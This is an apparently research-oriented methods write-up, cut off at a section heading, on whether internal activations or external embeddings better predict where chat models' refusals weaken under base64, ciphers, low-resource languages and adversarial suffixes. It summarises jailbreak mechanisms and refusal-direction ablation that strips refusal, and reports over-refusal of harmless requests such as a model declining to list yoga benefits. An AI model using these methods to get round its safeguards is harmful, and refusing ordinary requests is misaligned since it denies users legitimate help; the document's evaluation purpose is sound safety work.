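# Internal Activation Distance and External Embedding Distance on Encoded and Multilingual Prompts: Which Tracks Refusal?

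## The two distances and what refusal has to do with them

Safety training teaches chat assistants built on large language models to refuse some requests. This refusal can weaken when a user writes in a less common language, in a cipher, in base64 (a scheme that rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols), or in English with a string of odd characters at the end. To predict where it will weaken, a safety tester could measure how far a prompt lies from the requests that the model learned to refuse. The tester can measure this distance inside the language model under test, here called the evaluated model, using the numbers that it computes while it processes the prompt. The tester can also use an external embedding model, a separate model that turns a text into a single list of numbers. The two measurements can disagree, and no published study seems to have taken both on the same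 prompts and compared them with refusals. Any answer about which one tracks refusal better therefore has to be inferred from separate work on each.

The distance between two versions of a prompt depends on the space you measure it in. The question "How do I make bread?", which no assistant refuses, becomes `SG93IGRvIEkgbWFrZSBicmVhZD8=` in base64 and "Báwo ni mo ṣe lè ṣe búrẹ́dì?" in Yoruba, a West African language. Both versions are very close to the English in meaning. In spelling, the base64 string has almost nothing in common with the English, while the Yoruba keeps the alphabet, the question mark and a borrowed word for bread.

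### Tokens, layers and vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word often takes one token, while text in a language the vocabulary covers poorly takes many more. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, counted an average of 79 tokens per sentence across 200 languages with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer, and 44 with a vocabulary they had extended for those languages. Base64 regroups every three bytes as four characters regardless of where words begin, so the tokens of the encoded sentence don't line up with the words of the original.

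The model gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) adds a further transformation. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream. An activation here is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. The activation at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt because attention draws on all earlier tokens. Internal distance is the distance between such activations, with the layer and token position stated because the result can change with either.

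An external embedding model is often the same kind of network used for a different purpose. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general language model, appends an end-of-text token to the input and keeps the last layer's vector at that token, which has 4,096 numbers in the largest version. So the external vector is also an activation, but it comes from a different model that was trained differently.

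### How an embedding model learns what counts as near

That training is contrastive: it rewards the model for giving similar vectors to texts that belong together and dissimilar vectors to texts that do not. A simple early form appears in *Effective Parallel Corpus Mining using Bilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018). Let a sentence $x$ have the vector $\mathbf{u}$ and its true translation $y$ the vector $\mathbf{v}$. The model assigns the translation the probability

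$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}}{\sum_{\bar y} e^{\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate sentences. Training pushes this probability up, and the only way to do so is to raise the dot product with the true translation relative to the others. The loss that Zhang and colleagues use has the same shape:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(q_i,\,d_i^{+})/\tau}}{Z_i}$$

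Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $d_i^{+}$ is the text that belongs with $q_i$, the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss penalizes near misses, and $Z_i$ is the sum of the same exponential over the correct text and a set of incorrect ones. Janeiro and colleagues generate difficult incorrect texts, so that training has to separate "It was carrying a special mission unit" from "It was not carrying a special mission unit", which shares nearly every word with it.

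What counts as "near" therefore depends on the pairs used in training. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists translation pairs, but also titles with their articles, comments with their replies and questions with their answers. After such training, the bread question should be near its Yoruba version and may well be near a recipe. The list doesn't include sentences paired with their base64 forms, so the loss doesn't directly pull those together. A weak link is still possible if the embedding model began as a general language model, because base64 may have been in its earlier training data. The loss doesn't involve refusal either, so if external distance tracks an evaluated model's refusals, it is because both happen to depend on the request's meaning or form.

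### The reference set and the formulas

So far the distance has run between two versions of one sentence. The tester's distance runs from a prompt to a reference set: the prompts used in safety training or, where the developer keeps these secret, plain-English requests that the evaluated model reliably refuses. Write $f(x)$ for the vector of prompt $x$ in whichever space the tester has chosen. The basic measure between two vectors is cosine distance,

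$$d(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. It ignores length.

To get from pairs to a set, the tester can average over the $k$ nearest members of the reference set, $N_k(x)$:

$$D_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r \in N_k(x)} d\big(f(x), f(r)\big)$$

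This suits a reference set made of several separate topics, since a prompt needs to be close to only a few members to count as near. With a small $k$, one odd neighbour can distort the result, while a large $k$ mixes the topics together.

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as one cloud with the mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction:

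$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\boldsymbol\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance in effect measures how many standard deviations away a prompt is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. A prompt 3 units out along the wide axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a prompt only 1.5 units out along the narrow axis has a distance of 3. A few hundred reference prompts are too few to estimate the covariance of 4,096 numbers. The resulting matrix has no inverse, so the tester has to add a small constant to its diagonal or first reduce the number of dimensions.

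*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the first, pairwise kind inside Llama 3.3 70B. It compares the model's activations for English sentences with those for the same sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 artificial encodings, including base64. The score is the average cosine similarity between a sentence and its own translated or encoded version, minus the average between sentences that do not match. It was much lower for the encodings than for the natural languages, so the Yoruba bread question is probably closer to the English one than the base64 string is, at least inside that model. However, an average over 53 languages may hide a poor result for any one of them.

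### Two prompts in opposite order

The two spaces can rank the same prompts differently, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented, and its vectors have two coordinates instead of the thousands that real ones have. The reference set has two members. Prompt P might be a translation, and prompt Q an English request followed by stray characters.

| | External vector | Internal vector |
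|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Reference prompt 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Prompt P | (0.96, 0.28) | (1, 0) |
| Prompt Q | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Mean distance of P, with k = 2 | 0.052 | 0.70 |
| Mean distance of Q, with k = 2 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine distance is one minus the dot product. In the external embedding space, P's distances to the two reference prompts are 0.04 and 0.064, with a mean of 0.052. In the evaluated model's internal activation space, they are 1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.70. P is closer to the reference set than Q in the external space but farther from it in the internal space. Two prompts that the measures rank in opposite order are a discordant pair. If the evaluated model answers P and refuses Q, only the internal ranking matches its behaviour on this pair.

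The raw distances in the two columns can't be compared directly because each space has its own typical spread. An internal distance of 0.22, for example, is not "half as far" as an external distance of 0.46. Before calling a prompt near or far, the tester needs a threshold for each space, such as the distance within which 95% of held-out plain-English refused requests fall.

### Why distance should matter at all

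The reason to expect a link between distance and refusal comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways. One is a conflict between a model's objectives. The other is mismatched generalization. Pretraining (the first and largest stage, on a vast collection of text) covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may pick up abilities in areas its safety training never covered. Base64 was the paper's clearest example. Large models probably learn to follow base64 instructions during pretraining, and safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural.

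Wei and colleagues were right to hedge. They tested the idea by using it to design prompts, and prompts built on their two principles drew on-topic answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests in their evaluation, which covered models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This is decent evidence that the idea is a useful guide. But they had no access to activations or training data and did not measure distance, so "far out-of-distribution" remained a description of how the prompts look to a person.

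The hypothesis also sets two conditions, and distance helps test only one of them. The prompt must fall outside what safety training covers but within the model's abilities. If a text is so strange that the model cannot read it, the model will neither refuse nor give a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues used a third label, "unclear", for such outcomes. A tester who counts only refusals would see the refusal rate fall and might mistake confusion for a safety failure, so any such count needs a comprehension check, a separate test of whether the evaluated model can recover the meaning of the text.

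Later papers state the idea in explicitly geometric terms, sometimes without measuring representations. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, supposes that a model's representation of refusal is anchored to well-covered languages and that low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) lie far from it. The paper's metric, "Refusal Centroid Drift", is one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the other language to the rate in English, and Faruna acknowledges that it does not measure representations. The metric also needs care as a measure of behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts and 35% of those in Igala, a Nigerian language. The formula gives 0.61 for these rates, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between them. There were 14 prompts per language, and the English prompts were blunt while the others had a cultural framing, so the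 comparison varied more than language.

Newer evidence also suggests that safety training reaches further than a strict reading of the hypothesis would predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that multilingual safety training improved safety in languages absent from the training set almost as much as in languages included in it. A language missing from the safety data is evidently not always far from it. The same training often made models refuse more of the harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, so some of the extra refusal was indiscriminate.

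### Four possible verdicts

Suppose that distance does drive refusal, and that the evaluated model refuses the plain-English version of a request. The second condition is needed because most harmless prompts also lie far from the reference set, and answering them is not a failure. The outcome of interest is the refusal drop, which is the refusal rate on the plain-English request minus the rate on its altered version. Each prompt can then receive one of four verdicts.

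| External distance | Internal distance | Prediction about refusal | Where the bread question might land there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Both measures predict little or no drop | An English paraphrase |
| Near | Far | External predicts little drop, internal predicts a drop | A language that the embedding model covers well and the evaluated model covers badly |
| Far | Near | External predicts a drop, internal predicts little | Base64, if the evaluated model decodes it and the embedding model does not |
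| Far | Far | Both predict a drop, perhaps only because the model cannot read the text | An unfamiliar cipher |

Only prompts on which the two distances disagree can show which one tracks refusal better. Prompts on which they agree can still count against both, for instance if refusal collapses on a prompt that is close by both measures. A test set made up of English paraphrases and impenetrable ciphers could not settle the question, however large it was, because the two distances agree on such prompts.

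### The refusal direction

The table assumes that distance as a whole is the relevant quantity. Work on the inside of models gives reason to doubt it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and each of several token positions they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

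$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

For each model, they kept the candidate vector that had the strongest effect on refusal and disturbed everything else least. This vector is the refusal direction. When they erased it from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence that the models use the direction than a correlation with refusal would be. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that erasing a direction computed from English prompts greatly weakened refusal in other languages too.

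The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too strong. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, such as those based on safety or lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused.

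A prompt's displacement from the centre of the reference set has a part $a$ along the refusal direction and a part $b$ in all other directions, so its Euclidean distance from the centre is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one prompt has moved 2 units along the refusal direction, towards the answered prompts, and 12 units in other directions, as a change of language might cause. Its distance is about 12.2. A second prompt that has moved 6 units along the refusal direction and 4 in others has a distance of only about 7.2, even though it has lost more of what produces refusal. Whole-vector distance would therefore rank these two prompts in the wrong order for predicting refusal. An external embedding model cannot separate $a$ from $b$, because the refusal direction belongs to the evaluated model's activations.

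### Harmfulness is a separate matter

It would be tempting to read the refusal direction as the model's representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that the two are distinct, from experiments on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They took the average activation of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered, and scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

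$$s(h) = \cos(h,\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Activations group by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole input, a few formatting tokens later. The evidence comes from harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The answered harmful requests mostly fell on the harmful side at the earlier token, but with the answered harmless requests at the later one. The refused harmless requests mostly fell on the harmless side at the earlier token, but with the refused harmful requests at the later one.

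The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the earlier position. On Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. To show that the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Certainly". The answer generally stayed at "No" when they used the refusal direction instead, as one would expect if that direction mostly represents the form of a refusal rather than a judgement about the request.

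In the internal column of the table, what "near" implies about refusal depends on where the activation is measured. At the end of the instruction, an encoded request can be near the reference set because the model still represents it as harmful, yet the model may answer it anyway. At the end of the whole input, nearness should track refusal more closely, partly because the activation there already reflects whether the model is about to refuse. This gives an internal distance measured at that point an advantage over any external distance in predicting refusal.

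In some languages, models often register a request as harmful but don't refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, report that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, including Yoruba. A direction computed from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones, but the harmful prompts scored lower along it, away from the range associated with refusal. Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Erasing it also reduces refusal, to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 7B, so it is also a refusal direction by the definitions used here. The lower scores could therefore reflect a change in how the models represent harmfulness or in the signal that leads them to refuse.

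## Choosing the prompts and recording where refusal changes

To compare the two distances, the tester needs requests that keep their meaning while their form changes, and a record of how often the evaluated model refuses each version. The requests come from publicly available safety benchmarks. AdvBench and HarmBench are large collections of harmful requests in English, and JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 benign ones. The tester keeps each request in plain English and adds one version for each prompt family, which is a group of prompts altered in the same way. The families are base64, each cipher, each language, and English with a suffix.

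### A harmless twin for every request

If most harmful requests concern computer intrusion and most harmless ones concern cooking, a distance can separate them by topic alone. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless twin prevents this. The twin keeps the request's structure, length and as many of its words as possible, and replaces only the part that makes it harmful. JailbreakBench, for instance, pairs a request about cheating in online exams with a harmless request for a guide to getting an edge in them. *Minionese* built such twins for 385 AdvBench requests, and human reviewers confirmed that the twins kept the original structure and length.

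The tester then alters both twins in the same way. Twins of equal length in English stay equal in length under base64, because $n$ bytes always become $4\lceil n/3\rceil$ characters. For example, the 20 bytes of "How do I make bread?" become 28 characters. Translation can change the twins' lengths by different amounts, so the tester should compare their token counts again afterwards.

The twins also allow a check on each distance by itself. Suppose a harmful request and its twin lie at clearly different distances from the reference set in plain English, but at the same distance in base64. The distance then reflects the encoding but no longer distinguishes the two requests. It might still predict that refusal falls for base64 overall, but not for which requests.

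Removing faulty prompts can change the mix of topics in a set. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of 300 harmful requests into Chinese and Spanish and kept a request only if all nine of its versions passed automatic checks. Of the 300 requests, 190 remained, including none of the 45 about copyright and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The checking model judged that 24 English copyright requests had lost their original intent, although their wording was unchanged. A tester who filters this way should report the losses by topic and compare the two distances on the same surviving requests.

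### A stand-in for the safety training data

When the safety training data are secret, the tester has to decide which plain-English requests count as reliably refused. The tester can, for example, sample 20 answers to each candidate request and keep the requests that the model refuses at least 19 times. Candidates are easy to find. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, traces the harmful English prompts in earlier refusal-direction work to AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models.

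Many copyright requests will fail the rule. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 answers from each of four models to 876 harmful prompts and found that the models fully complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Larsen also removed near-duplicates, prompts whose spelling was at least 90% similar. Removing near-duplicates matters even more here, because a test request with a near-copy in the reference set will be close to it in either space. The tester should therefore keep each request and all its versions and near-copies together, in either the reference set or the test set.

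The stand-in shows where the model refuses, which may differ from where its training examples were. If the developer trained the model on refusals in Yoruba, a Yoruba prompt could be close to the real training data but far from the English stand-in. Both distances would then predict a refusal drop that does not occur. AdvBench requests are also mostly short commands, so distance from them partly measures style.

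The selection rule may also add to the advantage that internal distance already has at the end of the input, because it selects prompts based on the model's own refusals. To see how much the choice of reference set matters, the tester can repeat the analysis with sets from two different benchmarks. A better check is to use a model with public training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, and compare the reference set with the actual training data.

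### The refusal drop and its uncertainty

For request $i$ in prompt family $f$, with $n$ sampled answers to each version, the refusal drop is

$$\Delta_{i,f} = \hat p_{i,\text{plain}} - \hat p_{i,f}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\text{refusals}}{n}$$

Suppose the model refuses 19 of 20 times in plain English and 11 of 20 times in Yoruba. The drop is $0.95 - 0.55 = 0.40$. To see how far chance could have moved the two rates, the tester can use the Wilson interval, which behaves well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1:

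$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the plain-English rate lies between 0.76 and 0.99 and the Yoruba rate between 0.34 and 0.74. Newcombe's method combines them into an interval for the difference. Its lower end is

$$0.40 - \sqrt{(0.95-0.76)^2 + (0.74-0.55)^2} \approx 0.13$$

and the same calculation with the opposite limits puts the upper end at 0.61. Twenty answers are enough to show that refusal fell on this request, but they leave the size of the fall very uncertain. They can't reliably rank a request with a drop of 0.3 against one with a drop of 0.5.

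An average over many requests is more precise. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole requests, as Zhou and colleagues do, because answers to the same request tend to be similar. Faruna used only 14 prompts per language, so the intervals are wide. The model refused roughly 8 prompts in Yoruba and 5 in Igala, with Wilson intervals of 33% to 79% and 16% to 61%. Faruna interprets the order of the languages by refusal rate as following how much text each has online, but samples this small can't establish that order.

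These calculations assume that the 20 answers are independent and equally likely to be refusals, so the tester should sample them all at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is). Larsen sampled five answers at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Sampling 20 answers at temperature 0 therefore adds little information beyond the first answer.

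Some of the label changes came from the judge, the language model that assigned the labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed. Sampling more answers also does not show how much refusal varies between training runs. Measuring that requires several trained copies of a model.

### Three outcomes

A model's confusion lowers the refusal rate just as harmful compliance does, so the tester needs three labels: refusal, a useful answer, and an answer showing that the model did not understand the prompt. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for requests in African languages, with the labels "refused", "jailbroken" and "deflected", the last for answers that neither refuse nor do what the prompt asked.

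Averaged over the models tested, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages. Deflections accounted for 14.0 points of that 15.4-point drop, and harmful answers for 1.4. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8% while its harmful answers also fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.1%. A tester who defined compliance as one minus refusal would report that GPT-3.5's compliance rose from 44% to 82%.

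That definition is common. Ivanova uses it explicitly, with labels from WildGuard, an open moderation model, so the 92% compliance reported for Tajik may include answers that did not address the prompt. *Minionese* likewise counts an answer as a successful attack if WildGuard does not label it a refusal. The paper first discards answers as incoherent if they are in the wrong language, contain broken characters or are under 20 characters long. Nearly all answers passed this filter, but it would not catch a fluent answer that did not address the prompt.

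An example with invented counts shows what this does to a comparison of distances:

| Version of one request | Refused | Useful answer | Not understood | Refusal drop | 1 − refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 19 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.05 |
| Yoruba | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| ROT13 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "bread" becomes "oernq". It has by far the largest refusal drop in the table but produces no useful answers. A distance that ranked ROT13 farthest from the reference set would appear to predict refusal very well, even though it was actually predicting the model's failure to interpret the prompts.

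Counting every answer without harmful content as a refusal is also unreliable. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used an automated audit to classify 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The audit classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

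Suffixes can cause a similar failure even though the request stays in English. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimized one suffix for many harmful requests. Two Qwen2.5 models did not refuse, but they wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. These answers belong with the third outcome, regardless of how much of the request the model understood.

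Some answers fit two labels, because a model can open with a refusal and then supply part of what the user wanted. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal and scores the help given separately. Zhou and colleagues also ask their judges separately whether the answer refuses and whether it gives usable harmful help. A tester who wants three exclusive outcomes needs a fixed rule for mixed answers, such as always labeling an answer that gives usable help as a useful answer.

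### Checking comprehension on harmless text

A model can understand a prompt and still give an off-target answer, so a label such as "deflected" does not show that it failed to understand. In *TukaBench*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful *English* prompts, which it surely understood, and some of those answers were probably polite evasions. The tester therefore needs a separate comprehension check for each evaluated model and prompt family.

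The check that a model can read an encoding or language should use harmless text, because a model that declines to decode a harmful sentence looks the same as one that can't. One method is to encode or translate a sentence about bread and ask the model to restate it in plain English. Another is to encode or translate a question with a known answer and send it without explanation, as with the test prompts. Both are worth doing, since a model may decode a string when told it is base64 but otherwise treat it as noise.

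The harmless twins are useful for this check only if the model answers them. In *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 refused 72% of the benign English prompts from JailbreakBench. A refused twin still helps control for topic, but the refusal does not show whether the model understood the prompt, so the check also needs plainly innocent sentences of similar length and difficulty.

Orgad and colleagues planned to test base64, ROT13 and a combination of the two on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. None of the models could decode ROT13, so they reported no results for it. Llama could not decode base64 either, so they dropped Llama from that test. Without this check, counting non-refusals might have made Llama appear to have a serious base64 weakness. They scored the Qwen models' answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 for a refusal or harmless answer and up to 1 for full and specific harmful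 help. The average scores under base64 were only 0.139 and 0.112, and about a fifth of the answers scored above 0.3. These are fairly small models, and a larger or newer one may well read both encodings, so the result does not carry over to other evaluated models.

When a model only partly understands a prompt, the harmless check helps show whether refusal has also weakened. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio models on spoken requests. When the speech mixed two languages, compliance with harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-target answers to them rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Harmful answers to the matched harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. Poorer comprehension alone should have made harmful answers rarer, so on average something else had changed too.

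A tester comparing the two distances should report results for all prompts and, separately, for only the prompts that the model understood. Zhou and colleagues ran both analyses with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recovered both the instruction and the harmful content from 70.4% of their prompts. They were studying how much more often a model refuses when the instruction is in the foreign language than when the harmful content is. Restricting the analysis to understood prompts changed this gap from 5.3 percentage points to 4.6 for Spanish and to 6.0 for Chinese. They kept the unrestricted figures as their main result because translation affects which prompts a model understands, so the restricted set represents a different population of requests.

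### Translations and judges

A poor translation can reduce refusals by itself, because the model is right to answer a request that the translator has softened until it is harmless. Akinode and colleagues translated the prompts by machine, scored each translation from 0 to 1 with an automatic quality model, flagged scores below 0.50 as low, and then had two native speakers per language correct the text. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check machine translations into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and acknowledges that this can't guarantee that a prompt remains equally harmful.

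Translating a prompt back into English is an easier check, but the usual score for it can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues compare the characters of the original and returned text, and note that this does not measure meaning. "How do I make bread?" might return as "What is the way to bake a loaf?" and score badly, while a translator that left the sentence in English would score perfectly. It is more useful to give the returned text to the model as another version of the request. If the model refuses the original but answers the returned English, the translation may have lost the harmful meaning, so the drop in refusal in the other language is suspect.

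Answers also need to be translated or decoded before a judge labels them. *Minionese* translates them into English because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* decodes encoded answers and scores the meaning a user could extract. Refusals can still be hard to recognize after translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoid a direct no because it would be impolite. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these refusals. In 6 of the 10 languages the paper covered, the judge's labels differed from human ones by more than 5%.

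The accuracy of automatic judges varies widely between languages. In *TukaBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 79.8% of answers in Swahili, 60.6% in Yoruba and 57.0% in Amharic. Its average agreement over six languages was 65.1%, and two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, reached only 69.5% and 68.2%. The earlier finding that deflections replaced nearly all the lost refusals is therefore less certain, because it relies on GPT-4.1's labels.

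Results from India are better. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) of 0.81 to 0.84 between judge and humans in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the only labels are safe and unsafe. Agreement was lower on its finer scale. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports about 0.64 with four labels, including refusal and "ambiguous". Judges seem to agree with humans most on the two-way label, which doesn't separate refusal from confusion.

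Refusal is easier to judge than harmful help. Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 answers. The two automatic judges matched the human labels for refusal on 182 and 183 of them, and for usable harmful help on 178 and 177. The prompts combined English with Chinese or Spanish, so these results are weak evidence about Yoruba. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two refusal detectors on ten African languages. Its own detector found more refusals than the baseline, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. Refusal rates were higher in English with both detectors, but the size of the gap depended on the detector.

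A judge that misses refusals in one language creates a refusal drop where there is none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 90% of requests in both English and Yoruba, and that the judge recognizes 98% of the English refusals but only 75% of the Yoruba ones. The measured rates are 88% and 68%, an apparent drop of about 0.2. The tester can correct for this by having native speakers label a sample of answers from each prompt family. If the judge recognizes a share $s$ of true refusals and wrongly labels a share $e$ of other answers as refusals, the true rate is

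$$p = \frac{p_{\text{measured}} - e}{s - e}$$

With $s = 0.75$ and $e = 0$, the correction brings the measured 67.5% in Yoruba back to 90%. It also widens the interval around the refusal drop, because $s$ and $e$ are estimated from a limited number of human labels.

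## Measuring distance inside the evaluated model

To measure internal distance, the tester runs each prompt through the evaluated model and saves some of its activations, which requires access to the model's weights. The tester has to choose a layer, the part of its computation to save, a token position or an average over tokens, and a distance metric, and decide whether to centre and scale the vectors. Any of these choices can reverse how two prompts rank by distance. It's best to make them before looking at the refusals, because with enough combinations, one will match the refusal data by luck.

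### Choosing a layer

Verma and colleagues choose a layer for OMNIGUARD, their detector of harmful prompts, without using refusals or harm labels. They use the layer with the highest U-Score, which is their name for the similarity score described earlier. For $N$ English sentences $e_i$ and their versions $l_i$ in another language or encoding, the U-Score is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(e_i,l_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,l_j)$$

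where each sentence stands for its vector at the layer in question. Here is an example with invented vectors for two sentences.

| | "How do I make bread?" | "Where is the station?" |
|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Yoruba | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Base64 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The matching English and Yoruba sentences have similarities of 0.96 and 0.936, with a mean of 0.948. The mismatched ones have similarities of 0.28 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.54, so the U-Score is about 0.41. For base64, the matching and mismatched pairs both average 0.88, so the U-Score is 0. The model has given both base64 strings the same vector, so the vector can't show which sentence was encoded.

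Verma and colleagues computed the score at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B for natural languages and 20 encodings. Fourteen of the encodings shift the alphabet by up to seven places in either direction, and the rest include base64, hexadecimal and ASCII codes. For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. The encodings scored much lower, which Verma and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model fails to represent similarity of meaning in them.

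They then trained classifiers on four layers to detect toxic text. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 73.4% at layer 57, 68.26% at layer 75, 64.42% at layer 10 and 59.05% at the last layer. (The four scores given for the last layer actually average 58.1%, which makes little difference.) Four layers are too few to show that layer 57 is more accurate than nearby layers, but the last layer was clearly a poor choice in this model.

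Choosing the layer by U-Score favours layers that keep little information about the language, so translations will tend to be close to the English reference set at the chosen layer, even if the model refuses them less. A tester might then conclude that internal distance does not track the drop in refusals, when distance at another layer would have shown it.

Another option is to look for the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for models that take both images and text, using pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, like the twins described earlier. For each layer, they combine the width of the gap that a linear classifier can place between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and the distance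 between the groups' centres relative to their spread. The best layers were in the middle of the network, layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA 1.6 7B and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

However, the middle layers aren't always best. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2026) found that no single layer best separated harmful from harmless prompts across models and datasets. Its method, MLPM, learns how much weight to give each layer, and it relied mostly on middle layers in Mistral 7B and on the final layers in OLMo 2 7B. A tester who bases a result on one layer should therefore say how they chose it and ideally show the results for all the others.

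### What OMNIGUARD's accuracy shows

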